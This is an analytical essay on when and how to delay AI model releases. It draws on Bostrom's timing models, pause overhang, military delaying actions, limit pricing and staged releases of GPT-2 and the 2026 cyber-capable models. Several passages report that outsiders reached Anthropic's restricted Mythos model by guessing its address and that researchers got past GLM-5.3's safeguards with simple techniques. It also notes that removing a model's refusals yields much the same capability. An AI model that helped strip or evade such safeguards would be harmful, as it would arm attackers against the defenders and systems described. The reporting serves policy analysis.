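| Learning from use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
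| Learning in the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The case for delay is strongest when adoption is irreversible and tests can reveal the harm beforehand. Hacking ability in an open-weight model fits this case fairly well, because testers can measure it in simulated networks. Effects on schooling or social media fit it badly, because they depend on how people change their behaviour over time. Gans also notes that a laboratory may find a harm that disappears once people adapt.

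A small trial is a compromise between waiting and full deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* argues that a company that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own organisation, while a pilot brings that knowledge without a full commitment. The benefit to society is less certain. In Gans's model, a trial covering 10% of possible use has only a 10% chance of revealing a harm. A trial among trusted companies also shows little about what criminals would do with the same AI.

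### Lost benefits and lost lives

Delaying a useful model can lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites this figure as part of the harm of going without superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. An ordinary model would not prevent all those deaths, so delaying one by a day would do less harm. If a model brought forward treatments that prevented 1% of them, and a month's delay to the model delayed the treatments by a month, about 51,000 more people would die. In that case b would be large, but it would be far smaller for a model used mainly to write software.

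One reply is to delay only the dangerous systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for a long international moratorium, would let narrow AI for biology and medicine continue. This reduces what is lost by waiting without giving up much of the safety gain, provided somebody can tell which systems are safe enough. The paper lists how to do this as an open research question.

The reply doesn't fully answer Bostrom's argument, because he expects the largest benefits to come from superintelligence itself. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20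 years, the threshold falls to 33%.

In a model that allows launch to be delayed, the best wait is about eight months if the initial risk is 20% and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die each year in the model, and about 80% of them would have lived to benefit from a successful launch, so about 2% of people would miss that benefit because of the extra year. The best wait rises to 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50% and falls to zero if it is 5%.

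Bostrom thinks a pause is most valuable once the system exists but before full deployment, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that stage quickly and then slowing down. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% for a year, then at 5%. An initial risk of 20% drops to about 10% in 1.3 years, when launching becomes the better choice in his model.

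When Bostrom adds periodic tests that a system can pass or fail, the average wait grows by 1.15 years in one scenario and shrinks by about two years in another. The expected outcome improves further in both, because the decision can depend on the test results.

The main objection is that these calculations count only people already alive. In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. Others pointed out that existing people care about their children and about humanity's future. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim counting only existing people is right overall, only that it may be part of a more plausible view.

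The choice makes a large difference. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) examines what risk is rational for humanity as a whole and finds that risks of a few percent could be worth taking. Bostrom's results also depend on how much people value the distant future of their own lives. With an 80% initial risk and safety progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 14 years without discounting and 76 years with a discount rate of 3%. His numbers are a good reason to take the harms of delay into account, but they don't reliably show how long a particular delay should be.

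### A jump after the pause

A pause in training can end with a sudden jump in ability if developers keep accumulating chips during it. If a developer's computing power doubles every year, it has four times as much after a two-year pause and can train a much larger model straight away. Researchers call this an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire, and adds that the world would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

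Rivals can also close a gap faster after a pause. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to 5.7 months after both sides have kept to it for 24 months, because computing power keeps growing. Breaking the agreement therefore becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts.

It is less clear whether a jump raises the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during which nobody learns anything. If computing power doesn't grow, the pause only prolongs the world's exposure to a risky system. But if it does grow, the developer spends less time at each later stage, which reduces exposure there. In the paper's example, a pause lowers the total risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later. The paper acknowledges that this could change if moving twice as fast more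 than doubles the danger at each moment, as people who worry about overhang tend to believe.

A pause could avoid much of the jump that follows it by limiting new chips as well as training, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps afterwards. Both would be hard to enforce against an actor whose chips the defender can't count. Delaying only a model's release keeps training chips in use, but the developer continues to improve its models internally, so the next public release may be a larger step than usual. The problem is small for short delays. With computing power doubling every year, a developer has about 12% more of it after a two-month pause.

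## Delaying tactics in war and business

The calculations so far assume that the defender can impose a delay and choose its length. In a war, the other side tries to end the delay, and each side has to guess the other's strength. Companies face a milder version of this problem when they try to keep a competitor out of a market.

### The delaying action

The U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023) defines a delay as an operation in which a force under pressure trades space for time. The force slows the enemy and does as much damage as it can without becoming decisively engaged, meaning caught in a fight it can't leave. Gaining time normally matters more than causing casualties.

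The method works because an army on the march is not ready to attack. It travels in columns, and before it can assault a position it has to spread out, bring up its artillery and make a plan. A delaying force tries to make it do this again and again:

1. The commander picks several positions, one behind another, and has troops scout and prepare them.
2. A small screening force goes well forward to find the enemy and destroy its scouts, which makes the enemy move more cautiously.
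3. The main force opens fire at long range, so that the enemy has to leave its columns and prepare an attack.
4. The force leaves before the enemy can gather enough strength to pin it down. The commander usually sets the trigger in advance, such as the enemy reaching a certain line.
5. The force falls back to the next position, leaving obstacles behind it and keeping the enemy in sight.

The US Military Intelligence Service's *German Tactical Doctrine* (1942), a summary of the German army's methods, recommends placing delaying positions far enough apart that the enemy has to move its guns each time. If each position delays the enemy by three hours, eight positions gain a day. The delay ends when the delaying force reaches ground it can hold, passes behind other defenders or counterattacks, or when the enemy runs out of strength.

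Some of these steps also show how strong the enemy is. The screening force learns which roads the enemy is using and where its formations are strong or weak. Opening fire reveals more, because the enemy has to commit troops and guns in reply. *Retrograde Movements*, a chapter of an older US Army manual, recommends continuous light resistance to make the enemy use its whole force.

Choosing the positions and deciding when to leave them reveal much less, and both depend on an estimate of the enemy. How long a force can safely stay in one place depends mainly on relative strength. A commander who underestimates the enemy may stay too long and lose the force, while one who overestimates the enemy gives up ground unnecessarily. With more depth, the first mistake does less damage, because the commander can correct the estimate at the next position.

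The enemy is also making estimates, so *Retrograde Movements* gives the greatest importance to hiding that the operation is only a delay. An enemy that knew the defenders were about to leave could skip much of its preparation.

Commanders can order a force to delay the enemy for as long as it safely can, or to hold a line until a fixed time. The U.S. Army warns that a fixed time puts the force at high risk, because it must hold even if it can no longer get away. Commanders accept that risk when another unit needs the time, for example to finish a defensive position further back.

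### Avoiding battle: Fabius and Torrington

Hannibal of Carthage invaded Italy in 218 BC, and in June 217 he destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene, killing about 15,000 men. Rome then made Quintus Fabius Maximus dictator, an emergency office with a six-month limit. Fabius had good evidence of Hannibal's strength, since Hannibal had won two major battles in about half a year and had much better cavalry. But Hannibal was far from home and could not easily replace his losses, while Rome and its allies could raise new legions. Fabius therefore kept his army on high ground near Hannibal's, attacked his foraging parties, and refused a pitched battle.

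Fabius gave up farmland that belonged to other people. Hannibal burned his way across the Falernian plain in Campania while Roman soldiers watched from the hills. Fabius blocked the passes and nearly trapped him there, but one night Hannibal's men drove oxen with burning wood tied to their horns up a hillside. The Roman guards went after the lights, and Hannibal's army slipped out. Fabius's deputy, Minucius, demanded a battle, and the popular assembly gave him command equal to Fabius's. Minucius soon led his troops into an ambush, and Fabius had to rescue him.

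Rome kept avoiding battle for some months after Fabius left office. It went more than thirteen months after Trasimene without another great defeat and used the time to assemble about 80,000 infantry, according to the Greek historian Polybius. But the Senate wanted the war over and sent the new consuls to fight. On August 2, 216 BC, at Cannae, Hannibal's army of about 50,000 surrounded theirs. The Roman historian Livy put the Roman dead at around 48,000, Polybius at about 70,000. The Romans then went back to avoiding major battles with Hannibal where they could. He stayed in Italy until 203 BC and never took Rome.

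Fabius's policy of delay was working, but it was hard to keep up because people could see the burning farms and not the defeats he had prevented. The Romans who chose to fight at Cannae had plenty of information about Hannibal, but they wrongly thought a larger army would make up for his skill.

In 1690, England's government overruled its cautious naval commander, the Earl of Torrington. France was at war with England and the Dutch Republic, and King William III was in Ireland with much of his army. Torrington had 56 English and Dutch warships in the Channel against about 75 French ones. He wanted to withdraw towards the Thames, reasoning that the French would not risk landing an army while an undefeated fleet could attack its supply ships. Queen Mary's council feared the results of a retreat and ordered him to fight. He did so off Beachy Head on June 30 (July 10 in the modern calendar) and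 lost several ships, most of them Dutch, while the French lost none. He saved the rest partly by anchoring with sails still set when the tide turned, so that the French drifted out of range.

The French burned the small port of Teignmouth and went home. By the end of August the allies had a strong fleet at sea again, so the surviving ships had needed to deter an invasion for about two months. At his court martial, Torrington said the French would never have attempted an invasion while England had a "fleet in being". The court acquitted him, but William never gave him another command.

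Lord Torrington's phrase "fleet in being" became the name for a force that restrains a stronger enemy merely by continuing to exist. The events of 1690 are weak evidence for the idea, because France had no large invasion army ready that summer and many of its sailors were ill. Any claim that a threat delayed a rival's AI programme has the same problem, since the rival may never have intended to move sooner.

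### A show of strength: Yorktown and Osan

In April 1862, during the American Civil War, General George McClellan landed a Union army on the Virginia Peninsula to march on Richmond, the Confederate capital. The Confederate commander in his way, John Magruder, tried to make his force look much stronger than it was. The American Battlefield Trust's *Yorktown* describes how he paraded his men back and forth behind their defences where Union soldiers could see them.

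Magruder (1862), in *Peninsular Campaign Part I*, reported that he had 11,000 men. About 6,000 of them garrisoned fixed positions, which left 5,000 for 13 miles of line. Emerging Civil War's *On The March* (2022) gives a total of 13,600. McClellan, in *Peninsular Campaign Part I*, told President Lincoln on April 7 that 53,000 men had joined him, so his real advantage was four or five to one. Popular accounts often give a ratio of ten to one, which counts his whole army of over 100,000, much of which had not arrived.

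In another telegram that day, McClellan wrote that the enemy probably had at least 100,000 men, about nine times Magruder's number. His estimate included reinforcements that prisoners had told him were arriving with General Joseph Johnston. McClellan decided to besiege the line instead of attacking it, and began bringing up heavy guns. In an April 9 letter, reproduced by The History Place, Lincoln objected that the enemy would gain more from a delay than McClellan would.

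The Confederate force eventually grew to 56,000 men, according to the National Park Service's *Yorktown in the Civil War*. History of War's *Official Records of the Rebellion* shows that McClellan's secret service estimated 100,000 to 120,000 at the end of the siege. His overestimate had shrunk from about ninefold to about twofold, mostly because the Confederate army had grown. A serious attack in early April would have exposed the error. As late as April 16, Vermont troops broke briefly into the line at one of Magruder's dams, but nobody sent them reinforcements.

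Johnston, who took command in mid-April, wrote that "No one but McClellan could have hesitated to attack" (Johnston, 1862, in *Peninsular Campaign Part III*). He thought the position would fall as soon as the Union guns opened fire. *Johnston Plans A Retreat* (2012) reprints his letter of April 29, which told Robert E. Lee that the result was certain and only the time was in doubt. Johnston explained in *Report of General Joseph E. Johnston* that he stayed in case the enemy attacked and to gain time for weapons to arrive and troops to organise. He left on the night of May 3, just before the bombardment was due to begin.

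The siege had lasted 29 days, which the National Park Service says gave the Confederates time to assemble the army that later drove McClellan back from Richmond. The parades can't explain the whole delay. In his 1863 report, *Discovery of the Confederate lines at Yorktown*, McClellan blamed heavy rain, a river line stronger than he had expected, and Lincoln's decision to hold back a corps. By then he had reason to make excuses for a failed campaign, but he had already complained about the missing troops and the strong defences in his telegrams of April 7. Magruder's bluff probably mattered most in the first week or two, before Johnston's army had arrived in strength.

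A show of strength failed in Korea in 1950. North Korea invaded the South that June, and the United States flew in a small advance force under Lieutenant Colonel Charles Smith. General Douglas MacArthur hoped it would convince the North Koreans that a much larger American force was nearby. On July 5, near Osan, the 540 men of Task Force Smith met a column of 33 tanks followed by two infantry regiments.

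According to Appleman's *American Ground Forces Enter the Battle*, the American artillery opened fire at 8:16. The North Korean tanks drove straight through, and the last had passed the guns by 10:15. The Americans had stopped only four. The North Korean infantry arrived shortly before noon, and Smith ordered a retreat at about 2:30, with enemy troops on both flanks and his ammunition nearly gone. About 150 of his 406 infantrymen were dead, wounded or missing. North Korean losses were about 42 dead and 85 wounded.

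The Americans had badly underestimated the North Koreans. General John Church told Smith in a briefing that he only needed some men who would not run when they saw tanks. One artilleryman recalled that everyone expected the North Koreans to turn back once they knew who was fighting them. Garrett (2000) writes in *Task Force Smith* that Church knew several divisions were coming and how many tanks they had, but did not tell Smith. Smith's guns had six antitank shells between them, and there were no antitank mines in Korea. The artillery commander, Colonel Miller Perry, thought a few well-placed mines would have stopped the whole column.

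The bluff had no effect because the North Koreans didn't recognise it. One of their senior operations officers later said he had no idea the United States would intervene. Appleman suggests that the tank commander may have taken the Americans for another small South Korean unit. McClellan, by contrast, had information about the enemy from scouts, prisoners and an observation balloon, and he was inclined to believe the worst.

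The U.S. Army's *Task Force Smith honored at ceremony in South Korea* describes a six-hour battle that bought much-needed time. Garrett calls such claims a rewriting of history and argues that nobody told Smith to delay the enemy. Appleman, however, quotes a written order from Eighth Army headquarters to do so. The order may not have reached Smith, since his division commander told him to block the main road as far north as possible, and Smith told his men to hold for 24 hours.

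The timings support Garrett's doubts. The tanks lost two hours at most. The infantry lost about three, and perhaps more because it stopped to collect trophies instead of pursuing. Smith had prepared no fallback positions. Another American battalion was waiting about 15 miles to the south, but it had no artillery, tanks or antitank weapons, according to the official history on Korean War Online.

Garrett also points out that the number of available aircraft determined the size of the force. According to Appleman, a full regiment that went by sea reached Korea only a day later. Acting quickly gained one day but sacrificed most of the force's strength, which would not have been worthwhile even if the low estimate of the enemy had been right.

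### Limit pricing

A company can try to keep a competitor away by charging less than the most profitable price, which economists call limit pricing. It is not obvious why this works, because the company can change its price once the competitor arrives. In 1982, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proposed that the competitor, which doesn't know the company's costs, may take a low price as evidence that those costs are low and that competing would be unprofitable.

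Suppose customers buy 14 − p units a year at a price of p. A strong incumbent can make each unit for 2 and a weak one for 6. Their yearly profits at three possible prices are:

| | Price 10 | Price 8 | Price 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incumbent | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| Weak incumbent | 16 | 12 | 0 |

If no competitor could enter the market, the strong firm would charge 8 and the weak firm 10. After a year, a competitor decides whether to enter. If it does, the strong firm's profit falls to 28 a year and the weak firm's to 7. In the second year, the competitor would gain 3 against a weak firm and lose 3 against a strong one.

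If the competitor initially believes there is a 70% chance that the incumbent is strong, a weak incumbent can bluff by charging 8. This costs it 4 in the first year but saves it 9 in the second if the competitor stays out. Since a strong firm would also charge 8, the competitor learns nothing from the price. Entering would be worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.2 on average, so the competitor stays out.

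The bluff fails if the competitor sees only a 30% chance that the incumbent is strong. Entering after a price of 8 is then worth 1.2, so the competitor enters. A strong incumbent can prevent this by charging 6, which costs it 4 and protects 8. A weak one would have to give up 16 to protect 9, so it charges 10 and the competitor enters. Any price below 7 would be too low for a weak firm to copy profitably. The competitor can now tell from the price whether the incumbent is strong, so it enters against weak firms and avoids strong ones, just as it would if it knew their costs.

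The bluffing firm also has to guess what its competitor believes. If a weak incumbent thinks the competitor starts at 70% when the true figure is 30%, the incumbent charges 8, loses 4 and faces competition anyway.

A signal is good evidence of strength only if a weak sender would lose more by sending it than it could gain. Magruder's weak army lost almost nothing by parading, so McClellan should have given the parades little weight.

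Companies seem to respond to the threat of competition. In 2008 Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that American airlines cut fares on a route when Southwest Airlines began serving the airports at both ends but did not yet fly between them. The cuts fit limit pricing, but the airlines may also have been trying to win customers' loyalty before Southwest arrived.

### IBM and Control Data

Announcing a product costs much less than cutting prices. In August 1963 Control Data, a small Minnesota company, announced the 6600, which became the world's fastest computer. IBM's chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., asked in an internal memo how a development team of 34 people, "including the janitor", had beaten his much larger company.

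IBM introduced its System/360 family in April 1964, and later that year it announced a very large model to compete with Control Data's 6600. IBM had not yet built the machine and shipped the first one about three years later, in late 1967. Control Data complained that customers had delayed their orders to wait for IBM's machine and that it had to cut the 6600's price. In December 1968 it sued IBM for selling "paper machines and phantom computers".

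The customers' hesitation was reasonable. A 6600 cost several million dollars and its buyer would depend on it for years, so the promise of a better machine made waiting more valuable. Customers also could not check how far along IBM was. The announcement could slow Control Data by influencing customers, even though Control Data had good reason to doubt it.

IBM did have engineers working on the machine, and it denied misleading anyone. The companies settled in 1973, with IBM selling Control Data a valuable subsidiary at a low price, so no court decided whether the promise had been dishonest. The delay did not save IBM's product. IBM built fewer than twenty of its machines, while Control Data sold around a hundred 6600s.

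### What carries over to AI

The successful delays gave defenders time to build up their forces, as when Rome raised legions and Johnston's army reached Yorktown. A head start can also give software maintainers time to make repairs, but only if they have the people and money to do so. The public may also turn against the delay, as it did in Rome, because a withheld model is more visible to users than the break-ins the delay prevented.

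An army can learn about an enemy by making it deploy its forces. A government can do something partly similar by requiring outside tests before a developer releases an AI model, because the developer then has to show the model to get approval. But this works only for models that the developer wants to release in that country.

Bluffing is riskier in AI development than it was at Yorktown. McClellan slowed down because he expected to lose many men in a failed attack. An AI developer that overestimates its rival may speed up instead, as the United States did when it believed there was a missile gap with the Soviet Union. A weak company can also easily boast about planned data centres. Releasing a capable model is better evidence of strength because others can test it.

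An army that loses one position can fall back and fight at the next, and the enemy has to move its troops across the ground between them. A government dealing with a closed model has a similar fallback, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model after release.

With an open-weight model, the defender may have no ground to trade for time, because each new attacker starts with the full model. Maintainers can still repair their software, but a hospital can't move its network out of reach while they do. The last chance to restrict access comes before publication, so a defender who underestimates the model can't correct the mistake by restricting access later.

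## Staged release and the use of the time it buys

A developer that isn't sure how dangerous its model is can release it to users in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as a gradual opening in which the developer uses the time between stages to lower the risk, for example by monitoring for misuse and studying possible harms. The time between stages has no standard length. Solid research on social effects usually takes weeks or months, sometimes years.

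The developer first chooses who gets the model. Good early users can do something valuable with it, such as repairing software that millions of people run, and won't pass it on. A larger group gets more repairs done but is more likely to leak access. If each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200.

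The developer also decides what to watch, such as attempts to get past the safeguards, the progress of repairs and the strength of rival models. Before the first stage, it should set the conditions for widening, maintaining or withdrawing access, because a company with customers waiting has reasons to be lenient later. At each stage, it compares what it has seen with those conditions and decides again.

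The developer could leave some of these choices to an outside body. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose the early users. Auditors could then publish unflattering results with less fear of losing their access.

### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes four versions with different numbers of parameters, or weights. OpenAI published the version with 124 million parameters in February, the one with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August and the one with about 1.5 billion in November. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse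 on social media.

OpenAI released a stronger model to the public at each stage, so it could study a weaker version in public use before releasing the next. Outside partners could also test unreleased versions. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news articles from three of the versions and asked people whether they were credible. People found articles from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picked articles, the last increase in size made less difference than the one before it, which suggested that the final release would add relatively little risk.

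OpenAI also monitored forums known for disinformation and hate. It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted much of this discussion. They concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had believed. OpenAI had therefore probably overestimated the danger, but it could not learn from public forums what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing in private.

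During the staged release, a student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described the model well enough for motivated people to copy it.

A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked after 12 days.

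### Who got the 2026 models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave a small group access without sharing the weights. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after using up their credits. The aim was to give defenders a head start. Epoch AI later placed the model about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability.

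Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the first day. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the guess relied on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group kept using the model, though reportedly not for attacks. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access because the group did not have the weights. But this case became public, and criminals or spies would have tried harder to keep their access secret.

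OpenAI made its tools available to more people. On April 14 it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, to users who passed its highest level of verification (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). On May 7 it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for people protecting critical infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It said a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

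One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had set the condition for general release and judged that the condition was met. The US government soon had Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later let a vetted group of defenders use Mythos 5 again.

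By August OpenAI had organised its access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders the general GPT-5.6 Sol model without its outer filters, for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for work that resembles an attack, such as breaking into a client's system with permission. Users had to prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about their work. From September 1, individual users also needed a hardware security key.

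OpenAI's specialised models differ from its general ones more in which requests they refuse than in capability. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, while the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But in OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 1.5%. On another test, which involved finding flaws and writing reports about them, the specialised model did slightly worse than the general one. Vetted users mainly gain a model that refuses less, so an attacker who can remove the refusals from an equally capable model gains much the same thing.

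OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 to a handful of customers in its Daybreak Red tier, and planned to open it to the rest of the tier within weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. An attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine to use the Linux attacks, but can then take full control of it. By then Google had a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without hacking restrictions.

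### Found, repaired and installed

A head start protects people only if somebody finds the flaws, repairs them and installs the repairs before attackers have an equal model. Suppose early users find 50% of the serious flaws in some widely used software, maintainers repair 60% of those, and users install 70% of the repairs in time. The head start then closes

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%

of the flaws. Another 50% remain undiscovered, 20% have no repair, and 9% have a repair that users haven't installed. The last group may be the most exposed, because attackers can work back from a published repair, as in the Firefox case.

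In the earlier break-even example, hardening removed 60% of the harm from a dangerous model, and a two-month wait gained 30 and lost 20. If hardening removed only 21%, the same wait would gain 10.5 and no longer be worthwhile. The harm may not fall in proportion to the number of flaws, though. It falls faster if maintainers repair the worst flaws first, and more slowly if an attacker needs only one to get in.

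The search for flaws went well in 2026. Anthropic's May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks. Mozilla had found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as with an earlier Claude model. Nobody knows what share of all flaws this was, but OpenAI's researchers found 81 serious ones in Firefox in November, so the earlier search had probably missed a good number, even allowing for flaws in newer code.

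Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find there. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the count about five months into the project. The numbers cover flaws of every severity:

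| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Patched, as share of found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 0.4% |
| About September | 26,153 | about 2,500 | 421 | 1.6% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 1.7% |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May 22 and 12% by November 2. Among flaws that Anthropic classed as serious, they had patched 75 of 530 (14%) by May. These figures count released patches, and Anthropic notes that users may not have widely installed them.

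Most of the delay comes from people checking each finding. Outside security firms reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a report, and then the maintainer designs a repair. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, without the independent check. In May it said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

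Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. At that patching rate, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some of the unchecked reports are wrong and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

In May, Anthropic attributed the low number partly to timing. Most reports were recent, and by convention the finder keeps a flaw secret for 90 days to give the maintainer time to fix it. That explanation was weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, they would cover only 39% of those reports.

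Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without details. Anthropic withholds the details because they would help attackers before users update. Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, checked the public parts and found only 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, against 421 on its dashboard. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the maintainers are right, far fewer flaws need urgent repair than the headline numbers suggest, and the long backlog is less alarming.

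Companies that repair their own code move faster because they don't need to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to do the work. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that uses its public models to find flaws and propose repairs, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The same head start therefore helps a large software company much more than it helps the users of a small open-source project.

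### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Mythos Preview. It passed 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos. If these comparisons used the early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, they may make OpenAI's models look closer to Mythos than they were. Because OpenAI could monitor its users and refuse their requests, its catching up did not by itself end the defenders' head start.

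Open-weight models took longer. In June SecureWorld's *Alert* claimed that China's GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. Government tests rated it lower. AISI found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February) on short tasks and to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated break-ins. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. In July CAISI found Kimi K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 at building attacks.

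Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was much closer to Mythos Preview. The company announced it on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had predicted this outcome. But CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

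If the weights came out on schedule, around August 28, Anthropic's first partners had a head start of nearly five months. The organisations it announced on June 2 had less than three months, minus the time they needed to meet the security requirements. Defenders who waited until August 10 for GPT-5.6-Cyber had 18 days. Under the 90-day convention, a maintainer who received a report after May 30 could still have been within the normal repair period when the weights appeared. About two thirds of the reports Anthropic had made by November came after May 22.

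On June 2, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The earliest date in that range was December 2026, and GLM-5.3 came out about three months before then. The forecast may still prove roughly right for the industry, since GLM-5.3 came from only one company. But the first open release matters most to a maintainer planning repairs, and one who had aimed to finish by December would have been late.

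AISI's July estimate of four to seven months was more accurate. Counted from April 7, it gives a date between August and November, though AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the recent jump in ability. AISI's older estimate of six to ten months would have given October at the earliest. Defenders who relied on that estimate would have expected the actor to take over a month longer than it did.

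Z.ai's own two-week staged release was too short to do much. It first shared the model with selected partners, a process Baptista and Chen compare to Project Glasswing. They quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay was a notable step for a company with commercial reasons to publish quickly, but two weeks is about as long as maintainers need to patch one serious flaw. Z.ai had also added filters, monitoring and refusal training, but Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

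### Attacks and outages in the autumn

On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but used existing methods. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

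The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, though the agency's account doesn't tie it to any one model. If most attackers use familiar methods, defenders with a head start will prevent more break-ins by installing existing patches and requiring a second proof of identity at login than by finding another thousand unknown flaws. In the example, the 70% matters more than the 50%. But the agency could count only attacks that someone noticed, and those using unknown flaws are harder to notice.

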